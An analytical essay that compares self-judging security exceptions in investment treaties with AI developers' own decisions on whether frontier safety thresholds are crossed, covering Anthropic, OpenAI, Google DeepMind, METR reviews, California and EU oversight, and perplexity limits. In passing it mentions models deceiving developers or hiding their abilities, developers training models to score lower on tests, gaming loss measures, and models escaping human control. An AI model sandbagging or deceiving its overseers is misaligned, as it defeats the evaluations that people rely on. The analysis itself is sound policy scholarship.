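The tribunal borrowed the plausibility test from the 2019 WTO panel. It accepted that fighting drug trafficking and organised crime was an essential security interest, and that seizing land with a criminal history could plausibly serve that interest. The investors objected that Colombia had taken their property but not the proceeds of the alleged cartel members' crimes. The tribunal held that it did not matter whether another measure would have been more closely connected to security.

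The investors also accused Colombia of relabelling an old defence, because it had earlier said the seizure served public welfare. The tribunal answered that criminal investigations develop over time and may reveal a more serious threat than officials first saw. The published award redacts some of the evidence about those investigations, so outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion.

The hardest question for Colombia concerned its own forfeiture law, which protects people who bought property carefully and in good faith. The tribunal suggested that if everyone had agreed that the investors were such buyers, Colombia might have had to explain why its security still required the seizure. But the two sides disagreed, and the question was already before the Colombian courts, so the tribunal left it to them, along with any right to compensation under Colombian law.

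Under the method that Schill and Briese took from administrative law, the tribunal could have asked whether the prosecutors had considered the letter of September 2013, without deciding whether the seizure was necessary. The tribunal applied a plausibility test instead and did not ask that question.

If the treaty had contained a list like the GATT's, Colombia would probably have lost on this defence, because a cartel's control of land near Medellín is not obviously a war or an emergency in international relations. A list that included "national emergency", as the RCEP's does, would have given Colombia a better argument, though it would still have had to show that such an emergency existed.

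Each side paid half of the arbitration's $1.9 million cost, partly because Colombia had raised the exception so late. The investors also had to pay their own legal costs of about $20 million. ICSID scheduled a hearing on annulment for 4 and 5 May 2026, according to its notice *Angel Samuel Seda and others v. Republic of Colombia*.

### The same facts under three clauses

Suppose a foreign company owns a country's electricity grid. Hackers cut off power to 400,000 homes for two days. Nine months later, the government, citing security, orders the company to sell the grid to a local buyer. The government's own engineers had advised that new control software costing $30 million would remove most of the risk. The company sues for $250 million under an investment treaty, whose security exception could take any of three forms.

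A fully self-judged clause would read, "This treaty does not apply to a measure that a party considers necessary for its essential security. No tribunal may review that party's decision, including its good faith."

The government wins as soon as it invokes this clause, even if the company has an email in which the minister admits that the real aim was to enrich the buyer. The best argument for such a clause is that some governments will not sign a treaty that lets arbitrators examine their security decisions. With this clause they might sign, and investors would at least have protection in disputes unrelated to security. The government also does not have to reveal secrets. But the treaty does little to protect anyone who owns a power grid or a port, because a government can easily call almost any action against them a security measure.

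The following clause divides the decision between the tribunal and the government: "A party may take a measure that it considers necessary for its essential security, provided that it acts during a war or within twelve months of an attack on critical infrastructure. A tribunal shall decide whether the war or attack occurred. The party shall publish its reasons with the measure."

The tribunal finds that the attack occurred nine months before the order, so the government may rely on the exception. The company cannot win by pointing to the cheaper software, because the government decides what is necessary. The company could still win by using the minister's email to show bad faith. If the published reasons did not mention the attack, that would also count against the government.

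This design limits abuse because the tribunal can usually check the triggering fact without seeing secret plans, while the government still decides how to respond. Its weakness is that a government loses if it acts on a reliable warning before anyone attacks. The drafters could add "or a credible threat of attack", but a tribunal would then have to assess intelligence reports. If they removed the war and the attack from the clause altogether, as the USMCA's drafters did with the GATT's list, the tribunal could review little except good faith, and a government that invented an attack would lose only if the tribunal found that it had been dishonest.

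A fully reviewable clause could read, "A party may take a measure that is necessary to protect its essential security from an attack on critical infrastructure. A tribunal shall decide whether the measure meets this condition."

Now the software matters a great deal, because the government would have to show why the remaining risk justified a forced sale. It would probably lose unless its engineers had underestimated the danger. This clause protects the company best and gives the government a reason to look for milder measures before it acts. But the case could become a dispute between experts over how safe the new software would be, and two tribunals could disagree about it, as tribunals did about Argentina's economy. A government that expects this may refuse to sign the treaty or may ignore the award.

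The split clause seems the best choice for most treaties, as long as outsiders can observe the trigger. They can easily confirm that 400,000 homes lost power, but they would find it much harder to confirm a hidden flaw in control software that only the government had tested.

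## How AI developers decide whether their own safety thresholds are crossed

Outsiders cannot easily observe a dangerous ability in an AI model. Each of the leading developers has published a frontier safety framework, a policy in which it names the abilities it considers dangerous and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide for themselves whether their models have crossed these thresholds, much as a government decides for itself whether a self-judging clause applies. Since 2025 lawmakers and outside evaluators have gained ways to question these decisions, but hardly any of them can replace the developer's decision with their own.

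### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A developer first names a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of ability at which the danger becomes serious. The developer then tests each new model against this description. A model that reaches that level needs stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

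Test results are hard to compare with a threshold because they measure a system's performance rather than the real-world effect the threshold describes. Anthropic's first biological threshold, for example, concerns systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use a weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so developers use exam questions and planning exercises, and someone has to decide whether the results amount to significant help.

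A developer could reduce this discretion by fixing in advance which test results count. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced prespecified tests with a written argument that a model is far enough from each threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. The change is sensible because tests quickly become outdated as models improve, but it removed a standard that outsiders could have checked.

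### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. It sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned systems (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) in sensitive settings, and one for automated research.

Anthropic considers the research threshold met "if we determine" that either of two conditions holds. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. To qualify, progress must run at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation, rather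 than extra staff or computing power, explains much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the rate has doubled if that gain comes in a single year. The normal rate used in this calculation is an estimate of how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help.

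Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, make "the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the directors, usually learn of the decision afterwards. The decision needs their approval only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway.

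Crossing a threshold used to have stricter consequences. Until February 2026 the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. It now separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed in two situations:

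- It has or will soon have a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one.
- All competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs.

The argument about competitors is serious, because one company's pause might achieve little. But accepting it makes the promise depend on Anthropic's judgment of its rivals as well as of its own models, and the company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation exists.

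Anthropic can also change the policy, with the board's approval and after consulting the Trust, as long as it publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. It issued five versions between February and July 2026, and after the February rewrite it reworded the research threshold twice. Under the July wording, a steady overall pace of progress does not meet the threshold, even if Anthropic estimates that progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not show. That reason is fair, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross.

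### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels, High and Critical. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), a news report on the revision, a model with High capability could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and needs safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability could open new pathways to such harm and also needs safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

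Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025. The company's tests include an alert threshold below the critical level, to give it time to prepare a response. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity, but Google concluded that the model had not reached the critical level.

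| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First biological threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help for novices in making a known threat | Help for people with low or medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Evidence | Tests and other evidence, weighed in a written argument | Automated tests, with closer study by experts where needed | Early-warning tests, then a broader assessment |
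| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |
| Who may overrule | The board and the Trust, in cases that need their approval | The board | Nobody outside the company |
| What the company publishes | A Risk Report every three to six months, with redactions | Test results and safeguards when it releases a model | Model cards, and safety reports on some major models |
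| If rivals are less careful | It keeps its own plans but need not follow its industry recommendations | It may lower its safeguards, on conditions | It may reconsider how far it follows the framework |

OpenAI's provision on competitors attracted the most attention. AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The announcement is the most useful of these conditions to outsiders because they can at least see whether OpenAI has made it.

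### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had never used before, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not concluded that the model needed them.

Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that applied to Opus 4, the company could keep its ordinary safeguards only if it could show that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. Otherwise, it had to act as though the model had crossed one. Anthropic therefore did not have to prove that Opus 4 was dangerous before applying stronger safeguards to it.

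In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic did not think its evidence settled whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out, as it had been able to do for every earlier model. It called the new safeguards precautionary and provisional, and ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

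This is a good rule for a developer that judges itself, because doubt leads to more protection. But Anthropic gave up fairly little with this decision. The filters targeted a narrow range of weapons requests, most customers would hardly have noticed them, and the release went ahead. The decision is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if the same doubt meant cancelling a product.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also relaxed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic (2026) calls a minor revision. The company argued that few employees would be able to steal a model, and that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of users with access to a model without safeguards. It may well have been right, but a developer that writes the safeguards and also decides when they apply can change either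 before it has to act.

A similar doubt arose in February 2026 over an earlier version of the research threshold. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required "more subjective" assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for its most capable models, and replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

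### GPT-5.3-Codex: a dispute about what the framework requires

OpenAI faced the same kind of uncertainty that month when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It could not rule out that the model had reached the High level in cybersecurity, so it treated it as High in that category, which it had not done with any earlier model.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had breached its own framework by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, such as deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities. The group argued that the framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability.

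In its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had interpreted the framework as requiring these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and judged that the model lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked it, since OpenAI's earlier models already did very well on tests of long independent tasks.

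Outsiders can judge the dispute about wording because they can read the framework, but they are much less able to judge the model's autonomy, for which OpenAI relied on indirect tests and its own experts. OpenAI wrote the framework and could have clarified it before the release, so the ambiguity is a poor reason for choosing the more lenient reading. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 revision, had already criticised the High threshold for cybersecurity as vague and said it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse.

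OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation and does not appear to have announced any finding since.

OpenAI later announced that it had concluded "last night", from test results and expert assessments, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It had rated its previous models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High. OpenAI seems to have disclosed this quickly, but outsiders still depended on it to run the tests and report the result.

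### California enforces the developer's own rules

The Midas Project's complaint had a legal basis in SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, explain how they assess whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, and follow what they have published. Developers choose the thresholds themselves and may change the framework if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

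California can therefore ask whether a developer followed its framework, and a court hearing the case would have to interpret the framework's wording. The state has less power over the threshold determination. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, but excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A court might review a determination indirectly, by asking whether the developer could reasonably have believed it. An honest but unreasonable belief would not be enough, though a court would probably hesitate to call a determination unreasonable while experts disagreed about the tests.

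Developers have also started to keep their legal documents separate from their voluntary policies. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definition to separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit Californian and European requirements, and noted that its Preparedness Framework also includes practices the law does not require. This separation is legitimate, but an official enforcing a voluntary promise might first have to show that it appears in a document the law covers.

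### The European Commission can test the model itself

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed a 2025 code of practice that sets out how to do this. The companies define their own risk levels and decide whether a risk is acceptable, but they must send their frameworks and a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office. The code also requires independent outside evaluation in many cases.

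Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or have the model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can thus examine a model's abilities and act on its own conclusion, which neither California nor an invited evaluator can do. Formally, it would decide whether there was a systemic risk under the Act, not whether a model had crossed OpenAI's or Anthropic's threshold. But its tests could show that the company's determination was wrong.

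The Act mainly covers models that developers put on the European market, so the Commission may find it harder to act on a model used only inside a company. This is a significant gap for the research threshold, because a developer could speed up its own research with models it has never released.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's conclusions in much more detail, but it has no power to change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that conclusion for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, but they thought the report was "far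 from adequate" for confidently ruling out misalignment.

The October review examined the substance of Anthropic's conclusion, but only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, although it did neither. It has since widened METR's access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

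In November METR reviewed Anthropic's determination of whether its models had crossed a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the research threshold. Anthropic had publicly reported that research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

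In the policy's example, doubling means an 81-fold gain in a year, and a factor of 1.97 would mean about a 76-fold gain. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's wider finding as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Deciding whether the threshold had been crossed therefore required judgment, even though it was numerical. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the same evidence as showing that it "has already been crossed".

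METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. So readers outside the two organisations could not check much of the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the important redactions in general terms.

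On 10 November, five days after METR published these reviews, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had determined it had met the research threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration.

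METR's review may have influenced the determination, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier filing that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. Anthropic may also have been more candid in a filing because investors can sue a company that misleads them. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom, and the company did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected.

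Anthropic's plan for this threshold consists mainly of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, closer study of its models' behaviour, and published reports that outsiders review. It does not require the company to stop developing or releasing models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company went further on 30 November and paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described Anthropic's recent steps as voluntary and called for legislation on auditing and embedded evaluators.

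Anthropic must commission a full external review of a Risk Report only if it concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. A company that wrongly denied crossing the threshold could therefore avoid a compulsory review of that denial, unless the Trust asked for one. Anthropic has invited METR to carry out a review anyway. It also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but this check does not cover whether its decisions were right.

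*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. The last point is correct. But Gyges wrote before the November review, in which METR publicly questioned Anthropic's account of its own threshold. The review may not restrain Anthropic directly, but it gives lawmakers and investors something to act on.

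The lack of good measurements is harder to fix than an auditor's lack of legal authority. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of verifying and auditing safety claims because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Even an auditor with full legal powers would lack these methods.

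### The auditors due under the White House accord

Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. In December, Reuters reported that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027.

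An audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. An auditor might confirm that the right people saw the test results before a release, without assessing their conclusion that the model was below a threshold. The new standards could require more, but the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the standards are ready.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms partly as "police yourselves". This is a little harsh, since the accord requires outside auditors, but the companies will hire those auditors themselves and can leave the voluntary accord. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), the White House was considering whether to turn it into binding regulation.

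## Where the comparison between states and AI developers holds and where it fails

Hardly anyone seems to have compared self-judging treaty clauses with AI developers' thresholds, so the comparison still needs testing. The closest published criticism is probably *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which calls developers' voluntary commitments "self-referential" because the companies define safety, evaluate themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. This is close to what Gross called auto-interpretation. Much of what tribunals learned about reviewing states applies to developers, but most of the ways developers differ from states weaken their claim to deference.

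### What carries over

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold involves both facts and judgment. A reviewer can separate the two, much as WTO panels separated whether an emergency existed from whether a tariff was necessary. The facts include the model's test score, and the judgment is whether that score means the model could help someone build a weapon. A reviewer can check the score, require written reasons for the judgment, as Djibouti's treaty with France did, and ask whether the conclusion is plausible without substituting a different one.

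The facts are harder to establish for AI. Anyone could see in 2014 that Russia and Ukraine were in conflict, but a model's score depends on which tools the tester provides and how hard the tester tries to get good answers. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), companies often use internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reviewer would need access to the model and the test as well as the published result.

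### The 2019 panel's steps applied to a test score

Suppose a developer's framework sets a threshold that a model crosses if it could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. If a model scores above 60 per cent on a 200-question laboratory exam, the developer must determine whether it has crossed the threshold. A new model answers 142 questions correctly (71 per cent). The developer declares that the model has not crossed the threshold and releases it with ordinary safeguards. It explains that some exam questions had leaked into the training data, and that the model answered only 24 of 50 new questions correctly (48 per cent).

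The panel in Russia – Traffic in Transit first established that it had jurisdiction. A voluntary framework usually gives nobody jurisdiction, so suppose this developer has agreed to let an independent reviewer hear complaints.

The reviewer first decides whether the triggering fact exists. It does, because the model scored above 60 per cent, and the developer's opinion of the exam doesn't change that. If the framework had attached stronger safeguards directly to that score, the reviewer would already have to find against the developer. But this framework requires only a determination, so the reviewer has to examine how the developer made it. The reviewer should also check that the developer tested the version it released, as the panel checked that Russia had acted during the emergency.

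The developer must then give its reasons. The panel wanted a more specific explanation the further the situation was from war. The reviewer could likewise ask for more explanation the further the score is above the threshold. A short paragraph might be enough for a score of 61 per cent, but at 71 per cent the reviewer could reasonably ask for the new questions and the evidence of a leak.

Finally, the reviewer asks whether the conclusion is plausible. A leak could explain the drop from 71 to 48 per cent, so the developer would probably pass. It would fail if its only reason was that novices lack laboratory equipment, because by that reasoning no model could cross the threshold. It would also fail if it argued that a rival had already released a similar model, which might be a reason to release the model but doesn't affect what the model can do.

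This test is too weak when the danger is serious. With 50 new questions, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate could be above 60 per cent. Opposite conclusions can also both be plausible, as they were when METR reviewed Anthropic's research threshold. A reviewer who checks only for plausibility would have to accept either one.

A better approach is to change what the developer has to show. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, under which the standard was whether the company had "sufficiently established" that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold. A reviewer could apply the plausibility test to the claim that this has been established. It is plausible that the invented model is below the threshold, but much less plausible that 50 questions have established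 it. The review would be no more intrusive, but doubt would count against the developer.

### A finding that starts a duty

A state that invokes a security exception releases itself from a duty that already binds it, whereas an AI developer's determination usually decides whether its duty begins. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the idea of these policies in 2023, describes the policies' first goal as creating "forcing functions" for AI developers. But a threshold does not require the developer to act until the developer finds that a model has crossed it.

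A government that does nothing remains bound by its treaty, whereas a developer that makes no finding owes no further safeguards. To use the exception, a government usually has to take a step that other countries will notice, such as stopping lorries at a border, but outsiders may never learn that a developer had anything to decide. The burden of proof also favours the developer. A government that relies on a security exception has to prove its defence, while an outsider who alleges that a developer's duty has begun would normally have to prove that, often without access to the model.

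Lauterpacht's objection to promises whose existence depends on the person who made them therefore applies better to developers than to GATT members. It does not apply perfectly, because a model's abilities do not depend on the developer's will, and a clear threshold limits what the developer can honestly claim about those abilities.

A developer can remove this difference by applying stronger safeguards unless it shows that a model does not need them, as Anthropic's policy required for Claude Opus 4. The developer's finding that the model does not need them then releases it from an existing duty, as a state's finding does.

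### A policy with one author

An AI developer can rewrite a threshold after seeing its own test results, whereas a WTO member cannot change the security exception by itself, as the United States has found since 2024. EFA, an Australian advocacy group, points out that Google updated its framework before releasing Gemini 3 Pro, which may have reached the cybersecurity threshold in the earlier version. This does not prove that Google changed the framework to avoid its own rule, and companies often have good reasons to revise thresholds. But when a revision comes just before a release, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was sensible or merely convenient.

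The declarations by which states accept the ICJ's jurisdiction are a closer comparison, because each state writes its own and can withdraw it. Under the *Nottebohm* rule, a declaration's expiry does not end a case already under way. Developers could similarly judge each model by the framework in force when its training started. They could still improve their thresholds for later models, though they might have to spend several months using a test they knew was poor.

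In the Seoul commitments of 2024, developers promised governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risks, but the commitments let each company choose its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* criticizes the thresholds developers have set since then as ad hoc, with limited justification.

### Rivals that copy and people who cannot complain

Reciprocity sometimes restrained governments, because a state that interpreted a clause broadly could suffer if other states copied it. If an AI developer interprets its thresholds leniently and its rivals copy it, the harm falls mostly on the public. The developer may even benefit, because it no longer looks less careful than its competitors.

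The people put at risk by an AI developer's wrong determination also have little power to challenge it. When Russia restricted Ukrainian transit, Ukraine could bring a complaint to the WTO. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that developers have no forum in which they must justify their safety decisions, and that the people affected cannot in practice contest them. A Ukrainian exporter could not complain to the WTO either, but its government had the right to do so.

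In the United States, an injured person might sue a developer for negligence and use the company's own framework as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Such a lawsuit normally comes after the harm, which is too late for the disasters these frameworks are meant to prevent.

### Deference without sovereignty

Tribunals defer to governments on security partly because governments are responsible for protecting their people. A company that develops AI has no comparable public responsibility. Courts also often defer to directors' business decisions, but the company's shareholders bear most of the losses when those decisions are bad. If an AI developer wrongly decides whether a threshold has been met, the mistake can hurt people who have never dealt with the company.

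Deference to a developer must therefore rest mainly on its better knowledge, which it can share. A government may be unable to show intelligence files to a foreign tribunal, but a developer can show test results to an auditor in confidence, as Anthropic has done with METR. Once the auditor has the same evidence, it has less reason to defer. A government that wanted a company to release or use a risky model for national defence might deserve deference for that decision, but the company would not gain a sovereign's discretion by carrying it out.

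A legislature can also impose a reviewer on a company without its consent, whereas a government can refuse to sign a treaty that lacks a self-judging clause. Developers can lobby against a law or keep a model out of a market, but they cannot exempt themselves from the law with a reservation like the Connally Amendment. California and the European Union already give officials some power to question developers' decisions.

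The problem of consent arises again when governments try to regulate AI by treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which AI safety institutes, rather than developers, would have to be convinced that a model is safe. Governments would probably want an exception for their military systems and would have to agree on who decides when it applies.

### The case for developer discretion

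Developers usually know more about their models than anyone else. Their staff have seen the training data and the failed experiments, and they may have worked with a model for months before an outside evaluator gets access.

Measurements of dangerous abilities are also immature. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that at least twelve companies have published or announced safety frameworks, but finds that their risk thresholds are often implicit rather than based on measurable evidence of harm. This supports Anthropic's argument against deciding in advance which test results count.

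These are good reasons to let the developer make the first judgment, but they do not justify withholding the evidence or reasoning behind it. Immature tests also weaken a developer's own claim that its model is safe.

The hardest argument for critics of developer discretion to answer is that strict triggers can weaken promises. A company that expects a threshold of 60 per cent to delay its product by six months can set the threshold at 80 per cent instead, or describe it vaguely. It can also train the model to score lower without making it much less capable. The argument assumes only that developers respond to incentives, not that they are good judges of danger. OpenAI's recent proposal for an industry-wide limit is a useful test of this argument because the limit would depend on a number.

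### OpenAI's proposal for a limit based on perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower values being better. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the actual next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so the average loss is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the actual next token a probability of one half would have an average loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

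*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports OpenAI's scores and argues that developers should use perplexity as a shared measure. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached "a certain concrete milestone".

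OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, supported the idea eight days later in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted developers to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They did not propose a value for the first limit, or say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

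Outsiders can examine a published number without first accepting the developer's judgment. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures and found that log-perplexity had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. But they had to rely on OpenAI's figures because the company had measured its models on its own code.

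The number would determine when a developer had to stop, but someone would still have to judge whether monitoring had improved enough for it to continue. If the developer made that judgment, it would be releasing itself from an existing duty, like a state that invokes a self-judging security exception.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

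One drawback is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can greatly improve its abilities with almost no change in loss. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

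| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* about OpenAI's graph, which shows little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later.

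According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warned that a company could game the measure by making its loss look worse, at almost no cost and without weakening its model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never uses the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to every word containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones would be harder to find.

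Kaplan also objected that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen trigger could therefore fail to slow AI development and also make it more dangerous.

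Comparing companies is difficult too, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their average losses per token are 0.92 and 0.71. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. Developers could avoid this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

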